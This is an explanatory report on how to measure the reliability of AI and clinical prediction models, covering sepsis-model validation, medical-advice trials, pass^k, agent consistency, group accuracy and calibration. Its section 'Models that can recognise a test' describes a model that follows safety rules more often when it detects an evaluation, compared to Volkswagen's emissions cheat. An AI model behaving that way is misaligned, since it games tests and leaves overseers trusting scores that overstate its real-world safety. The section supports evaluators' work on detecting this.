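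The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* mostly attributes the model's lower accuracy to how Epic defined the task. Epic counted a patient as having sepsis if the hospital billed for it, and set the onset at the moment a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, mention another likely cause, that the model used antibiotics as an input. A risk score that rises because a doctor has ordered antibiotics may look accurate in a test, but it gives the doctor no new information.

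The Michigan team used a definition of sepsis closer to the US health authorities' and left out alerts that came after a clinician had already acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, thought the two sides disagreed about what sepsis is and when it begins, and he didn't consider Epic's analysis wrong. Epic's figure may well have been a sound estimate of performance on a task that hospitals didn't need done.

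Performance also depended on the patients. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* combined three studies with a total of 922,754 patients or encounters and found an average AUC of 0.65. Chance explained almost none of the variation between the results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 across outside studies, so the same product did slightly worse than random guessing in one place and matched Epic's best figure in another.

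Epic released a second version in 2022 that addressed some of these problems and that each hospital system can adjust to its own past data. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, using one clinical definition of sepsis throughout. It did better than the first version at every site. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. This time the developer's figure was a fair guide to the average hospital, but the hospitals still differed:

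| Health system | Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | AUC | Risk score needed to catch 60% of cases | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 39% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon | 44% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 72% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 60% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

Wong and colleagues think that sepsis patients already have when they arrive is easier to predict than sepsis that develops in hospital. If so, the two systems in the lower rows scored better partly because they had more easy cases, as in the arithmetic above. But with only four sites, this effect is hard to separate from other differences, such as the sicker patients at the Michigan and Oregon teaching hospitals. The fourth column matters in practice because a hospital that copied its alarm setting from another might miss far more cases than it intended.

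The figures also leave out some patients. The model can't make reliable predictions in a patient's first hour without a blood count result, so the study excluded anyone who met the definition of sepsis in that hour and had no blood count result. At Michigan this removed 30 percent of the sepsis cases. If the model catches 60 percent of the remaining cases and none of the excluded ones, it catches 42 percent of all cases.

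Finally, the alerts could have affected the labels used in the test. Under the study's definition, a patient had sepsis only if staff had ordered a culture and given antibiotics, and an alert may prompt staff to do both. Wong and colleagues compared sepsis rates before and after the new version was introduced and found no significant change, which suggests the effect was small. But the hospitals were already using alerts from the old version, so the comparison doesn't show what the rates would have been without any alerts.

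### Medical advice for the public

Language models now do very well on written medical questions. Someone who asks a chatbot about a headache has a different task, because they have to decide which symptoms to mention and what to do with the reply.

Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested this in a randomised trial with 1,298 members of the public. Each participant read descriptions of medical situations from a set of ten and had to say which conditions might be responsible and what to do, on a scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants used one of three language models, and a control group used any source they liked. According to the trial's 2025 preprint, *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, the models on their own named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases and chose the right action in 56.3 percent.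 People who used the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5 percent of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2 percent.

According to the summary in *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT*, people who used a model were no better than the control group at choosing what to do and were worse at identifying conditions. Participants often gave the models incomplete information and had difficulty using the suggestions they got. They were also only imagining an illness, which could have made them less careful or calmer than real patients.

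The trial used models from 2024, and a better model might ask about the missing symptoms. But a score on complete written cases wouldn't show that improvement, because those cases already include the symptoms. According to the preprint, conversations with simulated patients didn't predict the failures with real people either.

Professional training doesn't guarantee a better result. *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* also describes a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through diagnostic problems. Physicians who could use a language model did not reason significantly better than those with conventional resources, although the model did well on its own.

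### Microsoft's simulated cases

In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* that comes closer to a doctor's work than a written exam does. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the company's system, MAI-DxO, and a group of generalist physicians started with limited information about each case and had to ask questions and order tests before making a diagnosis. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80 and 47 percent. Park (2026), writing for the Korean news site iNews24, adds that there were 304 hard cases and that physicians without reference materials got 22 percent of them right.

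These results are good evidence that the system can choose useful questions and tests and combine the answers, which multiple-choice scores can't show. The emergency cases also partly answer the objection about populations. Journals publish cases because they are unusual, so a system could do well on them and poorly in everyday medicine, but MAI-DxO was almost as accurate on the emergency cases as on the journal cases. Its lead over the physicians shrank from 47 points to 33, mostly because the physicians did better.

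The answers in the simulation come from a case record, so it doesn't test conversation with a patient who forgets a symptom or misunderstands a question, which is where participants in the Oxford trial had trouble. It also doesn't test whether doctors would follow the system's advice, or whether patients would be better off if they did. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the study did not establish patient outcomes. Park reports that the technology site TechCrunch criticized the comparison with physicians because specialists or teams usually handle cases this hard, while the physicians in the study were internists and general practitioners. Microsoft has arranged with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston to study real patients, which could provide some of the missing evidence.

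### Models that can recognise a test

In all these examples, the model responds to a case in the same way whether or not it is part of a test. A model that can tell when it is being tested might behave differently during the test. In 2015, US authorities revealed that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars with software that detected the official emissions test and fully turned on the pollution controls only during it. Repeating the laboratory test would have produced the same good result every time.

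Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose. A language model could acquire a similar dependence from training, because its training data include many descriptions of AI tests and because developers may reward it mainly on tasks that look like tests. Suppose an agent follows its safety rules on 99 percent of the tasks it classifies as tests and on 80 percent of those it classifies as real. If it recognises 90 percent of tests and mistakes 10 percent of real tasks for tests, its compliance is

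in testing: 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.971

in use: 0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.80 = 0.819

If a model performs better on inputs that look like a test, its benchmark score will overstate its reliability in use, just as it would if the benchmark had too many easy cases. Evaluators can try to match the share of hard cases to the share in use, but this difference comes from whatever makes their test recognizable as a test. The score can also understate reliability, if the model answers less carefully when the input suggests that nothing real is at stake.

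*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models can recognise tests. The researchers collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asked models to tell them apart. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an AUC of 0.83, meaning that given one example of each kind, it would rate the evaluation as more test-like 83 percent of the time. The human comparison group scored 0.92, so many of the tests must have looked artificial to people too.

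This result gives a minimum for the total variation distance between the two collections. If two populations are at distance D, no method of telling them apart can have an AUC above 1 − (1 − D)²/2. An AUC of 0.83 therefore means that D is at least 0.42, so the general bound can't rule out a gap of 42 points between performance in testing and in use. Stronger models than those of 2025 may tell the two collections apart more accurately, which would raise this minimum.

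The study measured only whether models recognise tests, and a model that recognises every test might still behave the same way throughout. Evaluators can check for a difference by comparing a model's behaviour on pairs of tasks that are identical except for the clues that suggest a test. They can also build tests from real past requests, which makes tests harder to distinguish from real use, or compare test results with what they observe by monitoring the model after release.

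## Whether the model succeeds every time

An agent with an average success rate of 90 percent might fail the same tenth of its tasks on every attempt, or it might have a 10 percent chance of failing any task each time it tries. The average is the same in both cases. To tell them apart, evaluators must run each task several times and check whether the same tasks fail each time.

### Passing once and passing every time

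*pass@k* is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least one of k runs. *pass^k*, from the 2024 paper that introduced tau-bench, is the share it solves in all k runs. When k is 1, both equal ordinary accuracy. As k grows, pass@k never falls and pass^k never rises.

An evaluator can estimate both from n runs of each task, provided n is at least k. If c of the n runs succeed, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n, the estimates for that task are

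pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

and the evaluator then averages over tasks. The second formula gives the fraction of all possible selections of k runs that contain only successes. The first subtracts the fraction that contain only failures.

Suppose a model gets a question right in five of six runs. There are 15 ways to choose four of the six, and five of them leave out the failed run, so pass^4 is 5/15, or 33 percent. Every selection of four contains a success, so pass@4 is 100 percent. Counting selections this way gives the true pass^4 on average over many sets of six independent runs. Raising 5/6 to the fourth power is simpler, but that estimate is biased upwards, and here it gives 48 percent.

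### Two agents at 90 percent

The variable agent is the one that can fail at any task, and the steady agent is the one that always fails the same tenth of its tasks.

| Runs per task (k) | Variable agent, pass@k | Variable agent, pass^k | Steady agent, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 99% | 81% | 90% |
| 4 | 99.99% | 65.6% | 90% |
| 8 | over 99.99% | 43.0% | 90% |

Any agent that averages 90 percent has a pass^4 between these two extremes, 65.6 and 90 percent, depending on how its failures are spread over the tasks.

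The steady agent is better for a firm that runs the same ten jobs every night with nobody watching. Nine of the jobs work every night, and the firm will find out in the first week that the tenth fails and give it to a person. With the variable agent, each job fails about three nights a month, and nobody can predict which nights. Rabanser and colleagues also argue that failures on a fixed, identifiable set of tasks allow targeted debugging and guardrails. But somebody has to notice the pattern first, for example that the steady agent always fails on refunds that involve two currencies.

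The variable agent is better for a programmer whose software has good tests. If a repair fails the tests, the programmer can run the agent again, and within four attempts one will almost certainly pass. Rerunning the steady agent on its tenth task doesn't help. Someone who wants ideas for a birthday party may also prefer variety, and Rabanser and colleagues accept that consistency is a poor goal for brainstorming tools.

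If every request is different, arrives only once and does the same harm when it fails, neither agent is better than the other. Even then, their failures affect different people. The steady agent always fails a customer who needs only the tenth task, while the variable agent might refund one passenger and refuse another with an identical claim.

### Humanity's First Exam

On November 24, 2026, Google DeepMind released a benchmark that scores models on whether they pass every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes its 544 elementary prompts, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The name alludes to Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. The prompts form 136 families, each with a seed prompt and three variations. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test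 AI reliability* that 316 of the prompts include an image and 432 are private.

The main measure is family pass^4. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) explains that a model gets credit for a family only if all 16 answers are right, four attempts on each of the four prompts. The researchers sampled each prompt six times. This standard is severe, because even a model that gets 23 of a family's 24 samples right scores only 33 percent on the family. By the formula above, its chance of four right answers in a row is 33 percent on the prompt with the mistake and 100 percent on the other three.

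Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The best five got 96 to 98 percent of prompts right on a single run and 100 percent on family pass@4, the lenient version of the measure. On family pass^4 they scored between 80.5 and 92.4 percent, averaging 85.8. The top model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 97.8 percent on single runs and 92.4 percent on family pass^4. Google's own Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5 percent on family pass^4, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7, and the weakest of the 18 scored 18.6.

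If each of the 16 answers in a family had an independent 2.2 percent chance of being wrong, Astra would pass only 70 percent of the families (0.978^16). It passed 92.4 percent, so its mistakes must be concentrated in a few families. On these prompts it is closer to the steady agent than to the variable one. Its 92.4 percent score is the equivalent of failing about ten of the 136 families, with a sampling error of roughly 4.5 points either way.

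Misperceptions of images account for 73 percent of the wrong answers, including misjudged positions, directions or paths (31 percent) and miscounted objects (23 percent). Giving the models more time to reason helped much less with images than with text.

These figures don't estimate how often a model fails in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues selected prompts that models had failed. They kept a seed prompt only if at least one of five models from spring 2026 got it wrong at least once in four attempts. If each model had a 99 percent chance of getting a prompt right on each attempt, the prompt would be kept 18 percent of the time. At 90 percent, it would be kept 88 percent of the time. Reviewers also had to agree that a failure on the prompt would look absurd. Two of the five models were from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, so the filter may have made the exam slightly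 harder for Google's and Anthropic's models.

The exam also doesn't show that people are more consistent. Human raters averaged 90.8 percent on one attempt at the seed prompts, below the best models' single-run scores. A person answering four versions of a question four times each would probably make a mistake somewhere too. The results do show that a model can get nearly everything right on single runs and still not be trusted to succeed every time on a noticeable share of simple tasks.

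### Fifteen models, five runs each

Humanity's First Exam tests single answers. Rabanser and colleagues tested agents, which have more chances to vary because they take a series of actions. The final version of their study covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents attempted the 26 tau-bench airline tasks that have no known errors and the 165 GAIA tasks, which require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning.

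Each agent attempted each task five times. The researchers set the temperature to zero wherever a model allowed it, but results still varied. One reason is that servers handle requests in batches of different sizes, which changes how numbers round. A tiny difference early in an answer can then lead to a different action later. Users who need a higher temperature may see more variation than the researchers did.

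To measure *outcome consistency*, the researchers take the share p of a task's runs that succeeded and compute

consistency = (2p − 1)²

and average the result over tasks. Five successes in five runs give 1, four give 0.36, and three give 0.04. Zero successes also give 1, because the agent did the same thing every time.

The preprint used a different, incorrect formula. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's public results page, explains that the formula divided one kind of variance by another that was always smaller unless the runs all succeeded or all failed. Any task with mixed results therefore scored zero, whether the agent succeeded in three runs out of five or four. Four readers independently noticed the error. The corrected formula describes the five runs that took place, but it gives a biased estimate of what further runs would show. An agent with a 50%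 chance of success on every task would average 0.2 over five runs, although its long-run consistency is zero.

Even with the correction, outcome consistency was modest across all the models. From run to run, agents tended to choose the same kinds of action but in a different order, and the amount of computing they used on the same task varied widely. Princeton University's *Key Findings* adds that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models have more ways to approach a task, so their runs diverge more.

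They also tested *robustness*, or how well an agent's accuracy holds up when conditions change. They gave tools a 20 percent chance of failing, changed the format of the data the tools returned, and had a language model reword each instruction in five ways. Each score is the agent's accuracy under the changed conditions divided by its normal accuracy, capped at 1. Most agents coped well with tool failures and unfamiliar formats but differed widely in how well they handled rewording.

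An engineer might expect the opposite, since a rephrased request is a much smaller disturbance than a failed database query. The result may occur because a failed query usually produces an error message and the agent can try again, but nothing alerts the agent when it misreads an instruction.

Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports that GPT-5.2 had an accuracy of 60.3 percent. It kept all of that accuracy when tools failed, 89 percent of it when formats changed, and 87 percent of it when the wording changed. Rewording therefore lowered accuracy to about 53 percent, a drop equivalent to two of the 26 tasks, so small differences between agents on this benchmark could easily be chance. Rewording can also change a task by accident. For example, "three bags in total" and "three checked bags" are different requests.

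The robustness score is a ratio of two averages, so changes in individual results can cancel out. An agent that solves only tasks 1 to 5 with the original wording and only tasks 6 to 10 with the new wording gets a perfect robustness score, although rewording changed the result of every task.

### Should consistency be separate from accuracy?

The study's best-known finding is that reliability has risen more slowly than accuracy. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy climbed steadily, but the overall reliability score improved only moderately on tau-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. That score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, which measures how well an agent's confidence matches its results. According to the tracker, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7 were all noticeably more accurate than earlier models, but on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and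 Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Results also depend heavily on the benchmark. Princeton University's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists its consistency as 0.84 on one of these two benchmarks and 0.61 on the other.

Rabanser and colleagues built their measures so that an agent can't score higher on them just by being more accurate. They argue that capability guarantees reliability only at 100 percent accuracy, which agents are far from reaching on realistic tasks. Below that, two equally accurate agents can behave very differently, as the steady and variable agents do.

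The reply is correct, but the separation has a drawback, which four of the 15 agents in the tracker illustrate. The last column below follows from the first two, assuming five runs per task.

| Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Chance of solving a random task twice in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 80.0% | 0.85 | 75% |
| 50.3% | 0.55 | 36% |
| 49.9% | 0.67 | 40% |
| 16.7% | 0.80 | 10% |

The middle two agents support the researchers' case. They are equally accurate, and the more consistent one is somewhat more likely to succeed twice. But the agent in the last row has almost the same consistency as the one in the first, mainly because it fails so regularly, and nobody choosing an agent would consider the two similar.

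Consistency can even fall when an agent gets better. Suppose an agent always solves half its tasks and never solves the rest, so its accuracy is 50 percent and its outcome consistency is 1. After an upgrade, it solves each task in the second half about half the time. Its accuracy rises to 75 percent and its pass^4 from 50 to 53 percent, but its long-run consistency drops to 0.5. The upgraded agent is at least as good as the old one on every task, and pass^k reflects this because it never falls when an agent's chance of success on a task rises.

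The slow rise in overall reliability is also partly due to the scales used. Accuracy in the tracker runs from 16.7 to 80.0 percent, while robustness, which makes up a third of the reliability score, is already above 0.9 for 12 of the 15 agents and has little room to improve. The data show directly that the newest agents still vary from run to run. The claim that reliability has improved "more slowly" than accuracy is harder to support, because a tenth of a point means something different on each scale. The six most accurate agents also have the six highest overall reliability scores, so in practice the two measures have diverged less than the headline claim implies.

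Someone deciding whether to use an agent should probably look at pass^k, which combines the two qualities in the way that matters to a user. Consistency is more useful to developers, who can use it to distinguish an agent that lacks an ability from one that has it but uses it erratically. These faults need different fixes.

The final version of the study also closed off three ways agents could find GAIA's answers, including visiting a public copy online. A leak like this can raise consistency as well as accuracy, because an agent that looks up the answer tends to get it right every time.

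### A hundred steps

Small differences in consistency matter much more when one task has many steps. If an agent gets each step right with probability s, independently of the others, and a single mistake ruins the task, then

chance of finishing n steps = sⁿ

With s = 0.99 and n = 100, that is 37 percent. The spam filter's chance of labelling 100 emails without a mistake followed the same arithmetic, but each of its errors affected only one email.

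The formula is too pessimistic about agents that notice their mistakes. If an agent makes a mistake on 1 percent of steps but catches and repairs nine out of ten of them, its effective error rate is 0.1 percent per step, and it finishes 100 steps 90 percent of the time. The formula is too optimistic if mistakes make further mistakes more likely. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviews 27 papers on agents' failures, including one in which web agents succeeded on 40 to 50 percent of short tasks but on less than 10 percent when the same tasks were part of a longer interaction history. The agents lost track of the goal and got stuck in loops. In other work, coding agents in long conversations reread files they had already processed and repeated tool calls that had already failed.

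The nonprofit evaluator METR measures a task's length in time instead of steps. It times human experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which an agent succeeds with a given probability. According to Albayaydh and colleagues, METR's 2025 study found that the leading models succeeded almost always on tasks that take people under about four minutes and less than 10 percent of the time on tasks over about four hours. The task length at which leading models succeeded half the time had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

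The philosopher Toby Ord has proposed a simple model of such results, in which an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured in human working time. Success then declines like a radioactive substance with a half-life h:

chance of finishing a task of length t = 2^(−t/h)

With a half-life of one hour, an agent would finish 95 percent of four-minute tasks and 6 percent of four-hour tasks, which is close to what METR found. The model also shows how quickly the manageable length shrinks as the required success rate rises:

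| Required chance of success | Longest task, if h is one hour |
|---|---|
| 50% | 60 minutes |
| 80% | 19 minutes |
| 90% | 9 minutes |
| 99% | 52 seconds |

If an agent fails at a constant rate throughout a task, the task length at which it succeeds 80 percent of the time is about a third of the length at which it succeeds 50 percent of the time. In METR's 2025 estimates, it was nearer to a quarter or a fifth. Variation in difficulty among tasks of the same length would explain the smaller fraction, because an agent would then fail some short tasks that are hard for it and finish some long ones that are easy. A constant failure rate is therefore a useful approximation, but not exact.

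If the lengths kept doubling every seven months, a half-life of one hour in March 2025 would grow to about eight hours by December 2026. In Ord's model, an agent with that half-life could finish tasks of only up to seven minutes 99 percent of the time. An agent that completes day-long tasks half the time could therefore still do poorly on much shorter work that has to succeed every time.

### Retries, votes and checks

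A developer can reply that nobody has to accept an agent's first attempt. The best models on Humanity's First Exam scored 100 percent on family pass@4, so they could produce the right answers, and people have long built reliable systems from unreliable parts. How well retrying works depends on what the developer can check.

With a perfect check, such as a password that either opens the file or doesn't, the developer can run the agent until it succeeds. The variable agent then solves 99.99 percent of its tasks within four attempts. Most checks let some wrong answers through. If a check accepts every right answer and a fraction f of the wrong ones, and the developer keeps trying until it accepts something, then

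chance that the accepted answer is right = p / (p + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the agent's chance of success on one attempt. For the variable agent and a check that misses half of all mistakes, this is 94.7 percent. No number of retries can improve on that, because each retry has the same chance of getting a wrong answer past the check. A check that misses only one mistake in ten raises the figure to 98.9 percent.

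Explicit rules are the easiest to check. A program can add up the cost of a trip and compare it with the budget, but it can't so easily check whether a summary of a contract is fair. Albayaydh and colleagues describe TravelPlanner, a 2024 benchmark in which an agent plans a trip that must satisfy many conditions at once. GPT-4 succeeded on 0.6 percent of the plans, and stronger reasoning models on about 10 percent. Adding outside programs that verified and criticised the plans raised the best result to about 65 percent.

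Voting needs no check. If the developer runs the variable agent five times and takes the majority answer, that answer is right 99.1 percent of the time. Voting would probably fix many failures on Humanity's First Exam, where the answers are short and easy to compare. But if an agent gets a yes-or-no question right only 40 percent of the time, a vote of five lowers its accuracy to 32 percent. The steady agent gains nothing from voting because its five answers to the tenth task are all wrong. Five runs also cost about five times as much as one, so a company with a million requests a day may not be able to afford them.

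Albayaydh and colleagues cite a study of ten leading agents on long tasks, in which neither longer reasoning nor more attempts reliably improved performance. The agents often couldn't tell which of their own attempts had succeeded. Complete repairs to a large program will rarely be identical, so the developer can't simply choose the most common one. Without a separate test, somebody has to read each repair.

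Both methods also assume that a failed attempt changes nothing. A second answer to a question about coffee mugs can replace the first, but if an airline's agent cancels the wrong booking, its next attempt starts without the seat. Developers can let an agent rehearse on a copy of the database, or require approval before any step that can't be undone. Pan and colleagues want evaluators to test separately whether an agent that acts on the outside world can recover from its mistakes. Neither pass@k nor pass^k can measure that recovery if the evaluator resets the database before every run.

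## From the average to the single case

An office worker finds an email from a hospital in the spam folder and has to decide whether to delete it unread. The spam filter is right on 95 percent of the office's email. That figure is an average across 1,000 test emails, but this one email either is spam or isn't.

The figure doesn't even give the filter's success rate on the emails in the spam folder. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 test emails were spam, and the filter caught 90 of them but put 40 genuine emails in the folder. It made 50 mistakes, so its score is 95 percent. But only 90 of the 130 emails in the folder, or 69 percent, were spam. Of the 870 emails it let through, 860, or 99 percent, were genuine. The worker has much less reason to trust the filter about this letter than the score suggests.

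### Groups within the average

*Worst-group accuracy* is a model's accuracy on the group of cases it handles worst, among the groups the evaluator has listed. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph of their face. *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?* (Buijsman 2023) reports that accuracy was around 99 percent for white men and 65.3 percent for the worst group, where a coin toss would give about 50 percent.

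If 80 percent of the photographs in a test showed people from the best group and 20 percent showed people from the worst, such a program would score 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.653, or about 92 percent. Someone from the worst group who relied on that figure would expect about one mistake in 13 but would get about one in three.

Evaluators can report worst-group accuracy only for groups somebody has recorded. Some groups are hard to think of in advance, such as letters with a scanned signature. Searching the test results for weak groups can help, but it produces false alarms. If the engineers split their 1,000 emails into 50 groups of 20, the worst group will more likely than not score 80 percent or lower, even if the filter's expected accuracy is 95 percent on every group. To find out whether the weakness is real, they would need to test the filter on new emails of the suspect kind.

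Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, group benchmark questions automatically. Their program compares the probabilities a model assigns to possible answers, and groups questions that the model responds to in similar ways. This divides each benchmark into between 2 and 20 groups. They then calculate a number from 0 to 1, called HARMONY, meant to measure how well the model's average score represents its performance across the groups.

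Let wᵢ be group i's share of the questions, aᵢ the model's accuracy on that group, and μ its accuracy on the whole benchmark. Each group gets a weight

vᵢ = wᵢ × exp(−((aᵢ − μ)/b)²)

where b is a scale based on how widely the groups' accuracies are spread. A group gets less weight the further its accuracy is from the average. Dividing each weight by the total gives shares p₁ to pₖ that add up to 1, and

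HARMONY = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + pₖ ln pₖ) / ln k

This equals 1 if all k groups have equal shares, and it is close to 0 if one group has nearly everything.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues calculated HARMONY for 19 multiple-choice benchmarks and 36 openly available models, and found large differences between benchmarks. They then removed questions that closely resembled others and scored the models again. Accuracy hardly changed on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions with high HARMONY, but shifted substantially on PubMedQA, which covers medical research and has low HARMONY. Part of this contrast may arise because the researchers removed more questions from benchmarks with lower HARMONY, up to half of the questions in some cases. As models got bigger, their performance became less even in the Qwen and Llama families, where HARMONY fell, and more even in the Gemma and OLMo families, where it rose.

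HARMONY is a poor substitute for each group's results. If a benchmark has three equal groups and a model gets 50, 70 and 90 percent on them, HARMONY is 0.98. It is also 0.98 if the model gets 88, 90 and 92 percent, because b grows with the spread. If one group has 80 percent of the questions and the other two have 10 percent each, HARMONY is only 0.58 for a model that is equally accurate on all three, even though the average then equals each group's accuracy. Someone who belongs to one of the groups needs that group's own figure, which HARMONY doesn't give. Uzunoğlu and colleagues recommend it as a complement to group results.

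### The generality problem

The letter in the spam folder is from a hospital, is written in Danish, has an attachment and arrived at night. The filter has one success rate on hospital letters, another on Danish letters, and another on Danish hospital letters with attachments. These rates may all be different, though each is correct for a class that includes this letter.

Philosophers call this the *generality problem*. Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, but every act of forming a belief is an example of many processes. The worker who deletes the letter is trusting a computer, trusting the filter, and trusting the filter about hospitals, and these processes aren't equally reliable.

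One proposed solution is to choose the narrowest class. Buijsman discusses a version by James Beebe, who proposed taking the broadest class that can't be divided further into parts with different success rates. Julien Dutant and Erik Olsson objected that the dividing continues until every class contains only successes or only failures. Somebody who multiplies positive whole numbers by adding them, for example, gets the right answer only for 2 × 2. The class "multiplying 2 by 2 by adding" therefore has a perfect record, even though adding is not a reliable way to multiply.

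Engineers who keep narrowing the class run out of data long before it contains only the single case. If the test set contains 20 hospital emails and the filter was right on 18, the Wilson interval for its accuracy on hospital mail runs from 70 to 97 percent. Only two or three of the 20 may be in Danish, which is too few to give a usable figure. A broader class gives a more precise figure, but it may not apply to the letter. A sensible compromise is to use a narrower class when there is a reason to expect a different success rate and there are enough cases to measure it. Both conditions take judgment, so two careful people could settle on different figures for the same letter.

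### Confidence that helps and confidence that doesn't

Many models can output a confidence score with each answer, which gives the user another way to classify a case. If the filter labels the letter spam with 60 percent confidence, the worker can look up how often it was right on other emails with the same score.

This works if the model is well calibrated, meaning that it is right on about 60 percent of the answers it gives with 60 percent confidence. But calibration isn't enough to separate right answers from wrong ones. That takes *discrimination*, the tendency to give right answers more confidence than wrong ones. Evaluators usually measure it by the AUC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half.

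Discrimination makes *selective prediction* possible, in which a model answers only when its confidence is above a threshold and passes the other cases to a person. Suppose two models would each get 900 of 1,000 cases right if they answered them all, but each answers only 800 and passes the other 200 to a person.

| | Useful confidence | Useless confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 99% on 800 cases, 54% on 200 | 90% on every case |
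| Right among the 800 answered | 792 (99%) | 720 (90%) |
| Right among the 200 passed on | 108 (54%) | 180 (90%) |
| AUC | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Brier score | 0.058 | 0.090 |

Both models are perfectly calibrated. The model with useless confidence really is right 90 percent of the time, but it can only choose its 200 cases at random, so passing them on doesn't improve its expected accuracy on the rest. The *Brier score* combines calibration and discrimination in one number. It is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the result, with a right answer counted as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better.

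A model can also discriminate well but be poorly calibrated. If the first model's confidence were 100 percent on the 800 cases and 95 percent on the 200, it would be badly overconfident about the 200, but a threshold of 97 percent would still separate the two sets. A user who took the 95 percent literally would rely on answers that are wrong nearly half the time.

The gain for the whole system depends on who handles the difficult cases. If a person gets 90 percent of the 200 right, the first model and the person together get 792 + 180 = 972 right. With the second model, the total stays at 900, so the person's work on 200 cases doesn't improve the result.

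Calibration is itself an average, so it can hide differences between groups. Suppose a model states 90 percent confidence on everything and is right for 99 percent of men and 81 percent of women. If the two groups are the same size, the model is well calibrated overall. A woman who relies on the 90 percent is still relying on an average, which overstates the model's accuracy for women. Evaluators therefore also need to check calibration within groups, where they will again have too few cases.

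In the February 2026 preprint of their agent study, Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent to rate its confidence after finishing a task. Calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, and the Claude models did particularly well. Discrimination had generally improved on tau-bench, a customer service test, but had mostly worsened on GAIA, a test of web research and reasoning. Recent agents therefore had a better idea of how often they succeed on GAIA, but many were worse at telling which of their answers were wrong, possibly because stronger agents no longer fail in obvious ways and their remaining failures look more like successes. The tau-bench results rest on only 26 tasks, so an agent that succeeds on 80 percent of them provides only about five failures for measuring discrimination.

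### How much review a target requires

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, worked out how much human labour useful confidence saves. Most of them work at Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers. They gave 16 agents 750 clinical audit questions, such as whether a patient in intensive care developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. An agent searches the patient's record, applies the medical standard, answers yes, no or one of two kinds of "indeterminate", and states its confidence as a percentage. Cases below a confidence threshold go to a clinician.

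The reliability of the agent and the clinician together is

R = c × a + (1 − c) × h

where c is the share of cases accepted without review, a is the agent's accuracy on those cases, and h is the clinician's accuracy on the others. No clinicians took part in this test, so the researchers assumed that h is 0.9. They used half the cases to choose the highest c that met a target, and the other half to check the result. For a target of 76 percent, two agents with almost equal accuracy compared as follows. The accuracy on accepted cases follows from the other figures and the formula.

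| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without any review | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| AUC of stated confidence | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Cases sent to review | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Accuracy on cases accepted without review | 78% | 84% |
| Accuracy with review | 82.8% | 85.6% |

GPT-5.4 needed a third more human work than the other agent, although the two would appear side by side on a leaderboard. Across all 16 agents, accuracy and AUC were essentially uncorrelated.

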